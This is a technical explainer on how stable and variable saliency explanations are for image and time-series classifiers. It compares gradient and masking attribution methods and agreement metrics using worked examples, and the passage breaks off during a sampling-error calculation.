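# Stability and variability of saliency explanations for image and time-series classifiers

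## What a saliency map is and what it means for one to be stable

A saliency map is an array of importance scores, one for each feature of an input, for one class that a classifier might assign to that input. The features are pixels in an image and time steps in a recorded signal such as an electrocardiogram. People usually view the map as a heatmap, with the strongest colours where the scores are highest. It is also called a "sensitivity map" or "pixel attribution map".

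The scores in a saliency map can change when someone computes them again, alters the input slightly or retrains the classifier. A map is stable if its scores stay nearly the same under changes that should not matter. Much of the difficulty in judging stability is deciding which changes should not matter.

### Classifiers, class scores and inputs

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one number, called a class score, for each class. The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, write an image as a block of numbers (colour channels by height by width) and the classifier as a function from such blocks to C numbers, where C is the number of classes. The raw score, or logit, can take any value. A final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, so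 the probability of "dog" rises when the logit for "dog" goes up and also when the logit for "cat" goes down.

A time series is a table of time steps by channels, where a channel is one sensor or measured variable, and its saliency map has the same shape. In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) point out that swapping two sensors only changes the table's layout, while swapping two time steps damages the signal. The table therefore differs from an image, where swapping either rows or columns of pixels damages the picture, although it looks like a small image and researchers often treat it as one.

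### Where the idea comes from

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, phrase the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" Asking this about a single prediction was new when Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) wrote *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. Most tools at the time ranked features by their usefulness over a whole dataset, and such a ranking can be wrong for a particular case. In the 2009 paper's chemical data, a group of atoms called an epoxide generally pushed the model towards predicting that a compound causes mutations, but it had almost no influence in steroids, which agrees with what chemists already knew.

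Their explanation was the gradient of the class probability at the input, which lists how fast the probability changes as each feature increases. For a classifier that separated handwritten twos from eights, the gradient at a "two" marked the missing strokes that would have made it an eight. They also pointed out that the gradient is zero at a point in the middle of its class's cluster, where the probability peaks, so the explanation is empty even when a single feature determines the class.

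Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a deep network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes and named it the "saliency map". They wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on one class score. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would give the ranking. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but a weighted sum approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient. They used the logit as the score rather than the probability, since lowering the scores of other classes is enough to raise a class's probability. The maps fell on the object often enough to help locate it. A simple procedure built on them had a 46.4% error rate in a 2013 localisation contest, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations.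 This is decent evidence that the maps track something real, but it doesn't show how stable a given map is.

### Five comparisons that share one name

"Stability" covers at least five different comparisons in this literature, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

The simplest test of stability is to explain the same input twice with the same model, so that any difference comes from the explanation method. Many methods draw random samples, so two runs give different scores. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) runs each method fifty times on every input and treats each feature's fifty scores as a distribution. It then finds the largest k for which the distributions of the top k features are clearly separated. The order of features ranked below k is unreliable. For time series, *Class-Specific Explainability for Deep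 Time Series Classifiers* (2022) repeats each explanation from five random starting points. A plain gradient always passes this test because nothing in it is random.

Stability is harder to judge when the input changes slightly. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually changed an image by an amount too small for a person to see and tracked the gradient at one pixel. The gradient varied widely, even though the network classified every intermediate image correctly. The map may be noisy, or it may accurately reflect a function whose slope changes sharply, a possibility they leave open. Researchers can at least exclude cases where the prediction itself changed. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of network-intrusion detectors, keeps only perturbations that preserve the predicted class and leave the confidence about the same. Others measure max-sensitivity, the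 largest change in the map within a given distance of the input.

A saliency map also depends on settings the user chooses. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and the user picks the amount of noise and the number of copies. Smilkov and colleagues preferred the results at 10–20% noise and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Adding copies brings the map closer to a fixed result, whereas changing the noise level changes that result. Changing the baseline, the reference content that stands for "feature absent", such as black or the mean colour, also changes the result. Sarpong and Commey describe the baseline as settling the question "Compared to what?", so the map for a new baseline may be a correct answer to a different question. Switching to another method is a larger change still. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues in which the typical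 rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

When the model is retrained, the input and the saliency method stay fixed while the network changes. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) compares successive checkpoints of one training run, or runs from different random seeds. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) compares feature importance across a "Rashomon set", a group of different models that perform about equally well. Two networks can reach the same accuracy by relying on different evidence, in which case accurate maps should differ. Baehrens and colleagues earlier took the same view of explanations for classifiers that label the data differently.

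The last comparison applies only to signals. A classifier usually processes a long recording in overlapping windows, so a time step gets a separate score in each window that contains it. Balestra and colleagues accept that these scores may shift because each window supplies a different context, and they require only relative consistency. Under their formal condition, two maps are inconsistent if one shared time step scores higher in the first window than in the second, while another scores higher in the second than in the first. Taken literally, this is too strict, because two time steps scored 0.9 and 0.1 in one window and 0.8 and 0.2 in the other would fail even though their order is unchanged. In their experiments they compared rankings instead, which fits their purpose better.

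### Stability without faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the model's output depends on. A method can be stable without being faithful. For example, a method that gives every feature a score of 0.5, regardless of the input or model, produces the same maps in all five comparisons, but they contain no information. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that minimising sensitivity alone produces this "vacuous constant explanation".

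Sengupta and colleagues found that a stable saliency method can fail to identify predictive features. They measured stability between neighbouring time steps on an index with a maximum of 1. A constant method scored 1.0, but the features it ranked highest had no predictive value (an R² of about zero, where 1 would be perfect prediction). The top features from multiplying the gradient by the input reached an R² of 0.87, although that method scored only 0.21 on stability.

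The constant method is hypothetical, but some methods in actual use have a milder version of the same problem. Li and colleagues tested seven methods, including guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass. Under slight noise, guided backpropagation's maps changed by 0.041 on average, compared with 0.168 for the plain gradient. Yet its maps for the most likely and least likely classes had a correlation of 0.99. For one photograph, the maps for "cat" and "bed" were almost identical, so neither explains much about why the network chose "cat". In the same tests, the maps from RISE, a method based on randomly masking the image, changed least of all (0.002) but still differed clearly between the two classes. A stable method can therefore still produce class-specific maps, although *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that reducing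 sensitivity may make an explanation less faithful.

### Measuring how far two maps agree

Variability is the measured spread of maps over reruns, altered inputs, settings or retrained models, and to measure it one needs a number for how much two maps agree. Suppose a method gives five features these scores in two runs:

| Feature | Run 1 | Rank | Run 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
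| B | 0.52 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 |
| C | 0.50 | 3 | 0.52 | 2 |
| D | 0.04 | 4 | 0.03 | 5 |
| E | 0.03 | 5 | 0.04 | 4 |

Kendall's tau is based on whether both runs put each pair of features in the same order. It equals the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five features make ten pairs. Eight keep their order and two (B with C, D with E) reverse it, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Identical orderings give 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1.

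Spearman's rho has the same range but uses the size of the rank differences. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. In this example, four of the five features move by one place, so Σd² = 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored features that the two maps have in common. The top two features are A and B in the first run and A and C in the second, so the overlap is 0.5. Some papers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. For the same maps it is 1/3, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

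The two runs would look the same as heatmaps, and the Pearson correlation of their raw scores is 0.999. In a rank measure, however, a tiny difference in score can move a feature by a whole place. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022), a study of text classifiers, notes that near-ties at the top and shuffling among unimportant features both lower tau, and recommends Pearson correlation instead. This objection to tau is stronger for images, where most of the many thousands of pixels may have scores close to zero. A low tau is therefore weak evidence of a real disagreement until one has also checked the top-k overlap or the raw scores.

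Kendall's W measures agreement among more than two maps. If S is the sum of squared deviations of the features' rank totals over m maps from the mean total, then W = 12S/(m²(n³ − n)), which is 1 when all the orderings are identical. If a third run repeats the order of the first, the totals for A to E are 3, 7, 8, 13 and 14, S is 82, and W is 984/1080, or about 0.91. The minimum is 0, but random orderings average 1/m, which is 0.33 for three maps, so a W of 0.4 from three runs is little evidence of agreement. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), which applies W to six network architectures ranking six kinds of attack, accounts for this by drawing a million random sets of rankings and counting how often their W is at least as high as the observed value. It adds that W measures agreement among the raters, "not the interest of what they agree on".

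None of these measures uses the position of a feature, so rearranging the pixels of both maps in the same way leaves tau unchanged. Structural similarity (SSIM), a measure from image processing, depends on position. It slides a small window over both maps, compares the average level, contrast and pattern inside it, and averages the results over all windows. Identical maps score 1. SSIM suits images, where it matters whether the high scores form one patch or are scattered.

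### The deletion and insertion tests

Agreement measures compare maps with each other, but to compare a map with the model, researchers often use two tests that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced in *RISE*. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, most important first, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. If the map ranks the pixels that the prediction depends on highest, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from an image without content and adds the pixels back in the same order, so a larger area is better. For signals, *TimeREISE* (2022) removes and adds time points the same way, starts insertion from a series of mean values, and tracks classification accuracy.

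Both tests must replace the removed content with something. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because the classifier may label an oval patch on a plain canvas as a balloon. Either way, the classifier has to score out-of-distribution inputs, images unlike any it was trained on, and its output on them can be erratic. Li and colleagues show an insertion run in which the probability of "aeroplane" jumped from near zero to near one after a few more pixels were added. For this reason, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion, which begins at the real image, to insertion, which begins far from it.

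## How importance scores are computed from gradients and from masking

Saliency methods obtain their scores in two main ways. Gradient methods use the network's internal calculations to work out how the class score responds to small changes in each feature. Masking methods replace parts of the input, run the classifier again and record what happens to the class score. A function of just two features is enough to compare them:

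f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

The function f adds its two inputs and caps the sum at 1. The input to explain is (1, 1), where f is 1, and the baseline is (0, 0), where f is 0. Either feature alone is enough to bring the output to 1, much as a classifier would still label a photograph of two dogs "dog" if one of them were painted out. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network that computes this function to illustrate saturation, where a feature matters to the output but its effect has levelled off.

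### The plain gradient and gradient times input

The plain gradient is computed from a trained network, one input and one class. For each feature i, it gives the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the class score changes as that feature alone increases. One backward pass through the network computes all of these derivatives. Training uses the same procedure, called backpropagation, to adjust a network's weights. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) explains that training stops the pass just before the input because it does not change the pixels. To produce a saliency map, the pass must continue to the input.

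A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three absolute values as the pixel's score. A high score means that a small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot, but it doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the class score. Smilkov and colleagues found that photographs gave clearer maps without the sign. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one, though both are evidence for "ball". Handwritten digits in the standard test set are always white on black, so the sign is informative there. Smilkov and colleagues also cap the scores at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have such large gradients that the rest of the heatmap can otherwise look almost black.

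At the point (1, 1) in the example, the features sum to 2, well past the level where f stops rising. A small change to either feature leaves f at 1, so the gradient is (0, 0). This derivative is correct, but it does not mean that neither feature mattered.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate its purpose with a model of a person's capital in ten years' time, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the total and the second only $10,000. Gradient times input gives these contributions,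 which rank the first investment above the second. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a "local" attribution because it describes tiny changes around the input, and the contributions "global" because they compare the input with a baseline.

Gradient times input uses a baseline of zero, even though the user never chooses one. It treats the slope at the input as constant all the way down to zero. This is exact for the investment model but can be badly wrong for a network. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common building block of image classifiers, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the unit subtracts 10 from x before applying this rule. As x rises past 10, its score jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10, although the output is barely above zero. In the min(1, x₁ + x₂) example, the slope is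 zero, so the scores are again (0, 0).

Multiplying the gradient by the input also affects the map's appearance. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a pixel with value 0 always scores 0, so if black is stored as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. A sharp edge in the image can also appear in the map even when the gradient has no edge there.

### Integrated gradients

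Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points between a baseline and the input, rather than at the input alone. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, so that all features change together. It averages each partial derivative along the line and multiplies the average by the total change in that feature:

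IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the line passes through the points (α, α), where f equals min(1, 2α). The function rises until α reaches 0.5 and is then flat, so each partial derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, an average of 0.5. Both features change by 1, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5).

These scores add up to 1, the difference between f at the input and f at the baseline. Integrated gradients always has this property, called completeness, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change in f. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. A score of 0.5 means that an input feature contributed 0.5 to the change in the class score, whereas a plain gradient of 0.5 is only the rate at which the class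 score changes with that feature.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the true value. They advise checking whether the scores add up to the difference in output, and using more points if they don't. In the example, ten points give each feature a score of 0.4 if the slope at the corner counts as zero. The total is then 0.8 instead of 1, so more points are needed. A hundred points give each feature 0.49.

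Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the features. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ sets the minimum all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, switches the features on one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. It gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective". They argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play identical roles. This is a reasonable argument for choosing among paths, but it doesn't justify using a single path rather than, say, averaging over orders.

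### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces a coarser map because it uses the gradient at a layer inside the network instead of at the pixels. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer, where filters tend to respond to parts of objects and the grid still records position.

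The method first computes the gradient of the logit for the chosen class with respect to every value in every feature map. It averages these gradients over all positions in a map, which gives one weight per filter:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ,ᵢⱼ

Here y is the logit, Aₖ is the feature map of filter k and Z is the number of positions in it. The saliency map is the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero, ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ). Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because those positions probably belong to other classes. They found that the maps located objects less well without this step.

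For VGG, a widely used network of the time, Grad-CAM produces a grid of 14 by 14 values and stretches it smoothly to the size of the image. VGG takes images 224 pixels wide, so each value covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. A grid this coarse cannot show pixel-level speckle, so the fact that Grad-CAM maps look much cleaner than gradient maps is weak evidence that their scores are better. However, the maps did locate objects better. When Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the highlighted regions, the error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for boxes from the plain gradient on the same network.

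Vision transformers cut the image into patches and have no final convolutional layer. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses the usual workaround of taking the values from a normalisation step near the end of the network and arranging them in a grid by patch position. Grad-CAM cannot be applied to the two-feature example, which has no feature maps.

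### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to divide the class score itself among the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output, where the chosen class has "relevance" equal to its score, and shares this out backwards one layer at a time. A common rule, the ε-rule, gives unit i in the lower layer

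Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] × Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i sends to unit j (its activation times the weight between them) and zⱼ is everything that unit j receives, including a constant called the bias. If one unit sends 3, another sends 1 and the bias is zero, they split the relevance three to one. The small number ε prevents division by zero. Relevance is conserved from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the class score, apart from whatever the biases and ε absorb.

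*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that LRP, though its procedure looks quite different from a gradient, reduces to gradient times input when every unit's response is piecewise linear, as a ReLU's is. Ancona and colleagues proved the equivalence for the ε-rule in ReLU networks. The rule effectively replaces each unit's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The ε-rule therefore also gives (0, 0) in the running example, and all the relevance goes to the bias.

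With other units, the ratio can be very different from the slope. A sigmoid unit outputs about 0.5 when its input is close to zero, so at an input of 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule gave meaningless maps for networks with such units, with a few pixels taking nearly all the relevance. In practice, people combine several rules. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) recommends different rules for different layers, including a γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions.

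LRP's dependence on the network's internal structure can be a source of variability. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two ReLU networks that give the same output for every input:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At the input (3, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, f and g. DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues' method, which distributes the difference from a baseline layer by layer, gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP scores also differ between the networks. They object to this because training could end at either network, depending on its random starting point, so the explanation could change even though the classifier's behaviour had not. The objection doesn't apply to the version of LRP's ε-rule that Ancona and colleagues analyse, which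 equals gradient times input and gives (3, −1) for both networks. The two LRP results presumably differ because of how each rule treats the biases.

### Occlusion, ablation and permutation

Masking methods need only the classifier's inputs and outputs. The simplest is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). A grey square slides across the image, the classifier runs once for each position, and the drop in the class score shows how much the covered part mattered. Ancona and colleagues use a version that covers one feature at a time with zero, so that the score of feature i is

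f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0)

In the example, f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are both 1, the same as f(1, 1). Removing either feature alone does not change the output, so the scores are (0, 0).

Occlusion and integrated gradients both average slopes, but along different paths. Ancona and colleagues show that the occlusion score equals xᵢ times the average slope as feature i alone moves from zero to its actual value. Integrated gradients moves all the features together. In the example, occlusion of x₁ follows the line from (0, 1) to (1, 1), where f is flat, so x₁ gets a score of zero. Integrated gradients gives x₁ a nonzero score because the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses the region where f is still rising.

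The size of the square therefore affects the map. In one photograph that Ancona and colleagues tested, the map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. A plausible reason is that a small square leaves enough of the object visible for the classifier to recognise it, just as removing x₁ leaves x₂. Masking is also slow, because every position needs its own run of the classifier. Ancona and colleagues cite a masking method that could take hours for a single image.

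Feature ablation generalizes occlusion. The user divides the input into groups of features, such as image segments, sensors or stretches of a signal, and replaces each group in turn with the baseline. The resulting drop in the class score is the importance score for every feature in that group.

Feature permutation replaces the group's values with those from the same place in other inputs, instead of a fixed baseline. The inserted values are therefore real, but they may not fit their new surroundings. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* permutes patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so its maps look blocky. In the two-feature example, replacing x₁ with any other nonnegative value leaves f at 1, so permutation also gives (0, 0).

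### LIME and RISE

Removing one part of the input at a time misses effects that appear only when several parts are gone. LIME and RISE address this by removing many parts at once in random combinations.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to approximate any classifier near one input with a model simple enough to read. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, describe how it usually works for images today:

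1. An algorithm divides the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. LIME creates about 1,000 copies of the image, removing a random set of segments from each and filling every removed segment with its own mean colour.
3. Each copy receives a weight, which is larger the fewer segments it has lost.
4. The classifier scores every copy.
5. A weighted linear regression predicts these class scores from which segments are present, and each segment's coefficient becomes the importance score of all its pixels.

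The regression looks for a function g(z) = w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ is 1 if segment j is present and 0 if it is missing. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the classifier's score for the copy. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original image and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The default version also includes a small penalty on large coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues instead kept only a limited number of segments, ten in their image example, and set the rest to zero.

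The running example has four possible copies. The function f is 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for the other three. If all four have equal weight and there is no penalty, the best fit is g(z) = 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5). The fit is poor, since it misses all four values by 0.25. If each removed feature halves a copy's weight, the scores fall to (1/3, 1/3). As the weights concentrate on copies close to the original, the scores approach (0, 0), which are the scores from occlusion.

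Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not be faithful to a classifier that is strongly non-linear even near the input, and they suggest reporting how well the regression fits. They also describe a classifier that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no choice of segments could explain because the tone covers the whole image.

RISE needs no segments and no regression. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the average class score over all random masks that keep the pixel visible:

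S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1]

Here I is the image, M is a random mask of ones and zeros, ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, and λ is the pixel in question. RISE estimates this average from N masks by adding them up, each weighted by the class score of the image it produced:

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

E[M] is the probability that a mask keeps a pixel. It is the same for every pixel, so leaving it out, as some papers do, changes the scale of the map but not the ranking of pixels.

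Masks that switch individual pixels on and off could disturb the classifier much as deliberately misleading noise does, and there are far too many of them to sample well. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw a small random grid, enlarge it smoothly until it is slightly larger than the image, and crop it at a random offset. This gives the mask gradual edges, with values between 0 and 1. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that the formula is therefore no longer exactly an average over masks that keep the pixel.

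*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 masks made from grids of 8 by 8 cells. Every mask requires a run of the classifier. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes this computation as a serious drawback for microscope slides, whose images are very large.

In the example, f is 1 whenever a mask keeps either feature, so RISE gives (1, 1). Although these scores are twice those from integrated gradients, they don't imply twice the importance, because RISE scores have no natural zero and only differences within a RISE map are meaningful. If the function had a third feature that it ignored completely, RISE would give that feature the average of f over all masks, which is 0.75 when masks keep each feature half the time.

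Despite their different descriptions, LIME and RISE rank regions identically if both switch the same regions on and off independently, LIME uses equal weights and no penalty, and both use enough samples. Under these conditions, LIME's coefficient for a region is the average class score with the region present minus the average with it absent. The RISE score is the overall average plus a fixed fraction of that difference. When their maps of a real image disagree, the cause must therefore be the shape of the regions, the fill, LIME's weights and penalty, or the limited number of samples.

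### Why correct scores disagree

A second function helps to separate the methods. Sarpong and Commey use the product x₁x₂, again at (1, 1), to show that methods can disagree without any of them being in error. The product works like "and", since the output is zero if either feature is missing. The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) works like "or", since one feature is enough. With a zero baseline the scores are as follows:

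| Method | What the score measures | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Effect of a tiny change in one feature | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | That effect extended down to zero | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Occlusion | Effect of removing one feature | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the rise from the baseline | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| LIME, equal weights | Average effect over random removals | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
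| RISE, keeping half | Average output when the feature is kept | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

All these numbers are correct. Integrated gradients divides the output sensibly in both cases but gives identical scores to two functions that respond in opposite ways when a feature disappears. Occlusion gives them different scores, but these total 0 for "or" and 2 for "and", while the output actually changes by 1 in both cases. Occlusion is more suitable for finding out whether the classifier would change its answer without a certain patch, and integrated gradients for dividing up the evidence behind an answer.

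This conflict can't be resolved, because one number per feature can't describe how features combine. Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n, which a set of scores has if, for every group of n features, the group's scores add up to the change in output when the group is removed. For the "or" of two features that are both present, removing one changes nothing, so Sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires the scores to add up to 1, and no pair of scores meets both requirements. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, the ε-rule, DeepLIFT and one-feature occlusion satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly, and that in this case all five give the same scores.

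Real networks fall somewhere in between, so Ancona and colleagues tested how well each method's scores match the effect of removing groups of features. For a range of group sizes, they removed 100 random groups from each input and correlated the change in output with the sum of the group's scores, averaging over about a thousand inputs per dataset. Occlusion did best for very small groups and got steadily worse as the groups grew. On simple models it still did fairly well for medium-sized groups, but Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing the joint effects of many features. All the methods agreed on a very shallow text classifier that was almost linear.

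An image of a handwritten zero shows the same pattern. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space inside the digit, and occlusion did not. A person might prefer the integrated gradients map, because the hole is a defining feature of a zero. When pixels were removed in order of importance, occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect. Each map was better by its own standard, which would not have been clear from looking at the heatmaps.

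### Why raw gradients look noisy

The plain gradient of a deep network typically produces a speckled map, with high scores on scattered pixels that mean nothing to a person. Researchers have proposed several causes, which could all operate at once.

The speckle may be accurate, but Smilkov and colleagues think it more likely comes from the sharp fluctuations they observed in the gradient. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the creases. In the running example, it switches from (1, 1) to (0, 0) when x₁ + x₂ passes 1. A deep network has an enormous number of creases, and an invisible change to the image can cross many of them, so each pixel's score depends partly on which piece the image falls in. SmoothGrad averages gradients to reduce this dependence.

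Saturation removes the high scores from features whose effect has levelled off. A heatmap usually scales its colours to its own largest values, so the small gradients that remain can look important. Saturation explains missing highlights better than it explains speckle on an empty background.

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, objected that researchers had built many methods on these explanations without testing them properly. They proposed instead that the maps are noisy because networks don't filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. In the backward pass, a ReLU lets the gradient through whenever its unit was active, however little that unit has to do with the decision. If a patch of background activates some units in each layer, the gradient can flow through them back to the patch.

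Kim and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, after replacing the upper left corner of every training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random values. The patch contained no information about the class, and test accuracy barely changed, but the gradient maps still had non-zero scores across the patch. They conclude that saliency maps can be "untruthful", but note that not all speckle is irrelevant. Whether the maps are untruthful depends on what they are supposed to show. A non-zero gradient correctly indicates that the class score would move slightly if a pixel in the patch changed, so the network is sensitive to the patch. However, the experiment shows that sensitivity is a poor guide to which features carry evidence.

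In their next experiment, they took 100 correctly classified images, ten from each class, and outlined the object in each by hand or by mask. They then switched off activations in the network's intermediate layers, either on the object or in the background.

  

Switching off the object's activations reduced the lead of the correct class much more. Yet the filters appeared to respond to background and object about equally often, as the explanation predicts. Kim and colleagues judged this by inspecting the feature maps by eye and left measuring it to later work.

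Kim and colleagues also followed the gradient backwards through Inception v4, a much larger network. Scores on plain backgrounds were relatively small in the upper layers and grew as the gradient approached the pixels. They attribute this to repeated multiplication, which compounds small errors from layer to layer. Their remedy, RectGrad, passes the gradient through a unit only if the unit's activation times its gradient exceeds a threshold, and it removed nearly all the background speckle. This supports their explanation less than it may seem to, because a strict threshold in every layer would remove faint scores whatever their cause.

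Depth may also contribute. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) compares a network's gradients at neighbouring inputs and finds that they become less alike as layers are added. In an ordinary 50-layer network, they are indistinguishable from white noise. Residual networks, whose shortcuts carry signals past some layers, keep some of the similarity. The analysis covers networks with random weights at the start of training, so it suggests that deep classifiers have noisy gradients but does not show how much of the speckle remains after training.

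## Variation from random sampling, settings and retraining

A saliency map can change even when the input stays the same, because the method may draw different random samples, the user may choose different settings, or someone may retrain the classifier. More computation shrinks the variation from sampling towards zero. It does not reduce the variation from settings and retraining, because two different maps can each be the correct result of a different calculation.

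### Sampling error

RISE scores a pixel by averaging the class score over random masks that keep the pixel visible. If the class score varies from mask to mask with variance σ² and the masks are independent, the sum of N class scores has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², so the average has variance σ²/N. The typical error, called the standard error, is the square root of this:

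standard error = σ/√N

The sampling error of a RISE score shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many masks, and one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many. For example, the function min(1, x₁ + x₂) ignores a third feature, x₃, whose true RISE score is 0.75. That score is an average of class scores that are each 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.43. The typical error is 0.043 with 100 masks that keep x₃, 0.022 with 400, and 0.0043 with 10,000.

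Whether an error of this size matters depends on the gap between the scores. Take an image whose class score averages 0.3 over random masks, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and two distant regions whose true RISE scores differ by 0.01. Each mask keeps each region with probability one half. Only masks that keep exactly one of the two regions affect the estimated difference, and the standard error of that difference comes to about √(0.26/N). The order of the two regions is then this reliable:

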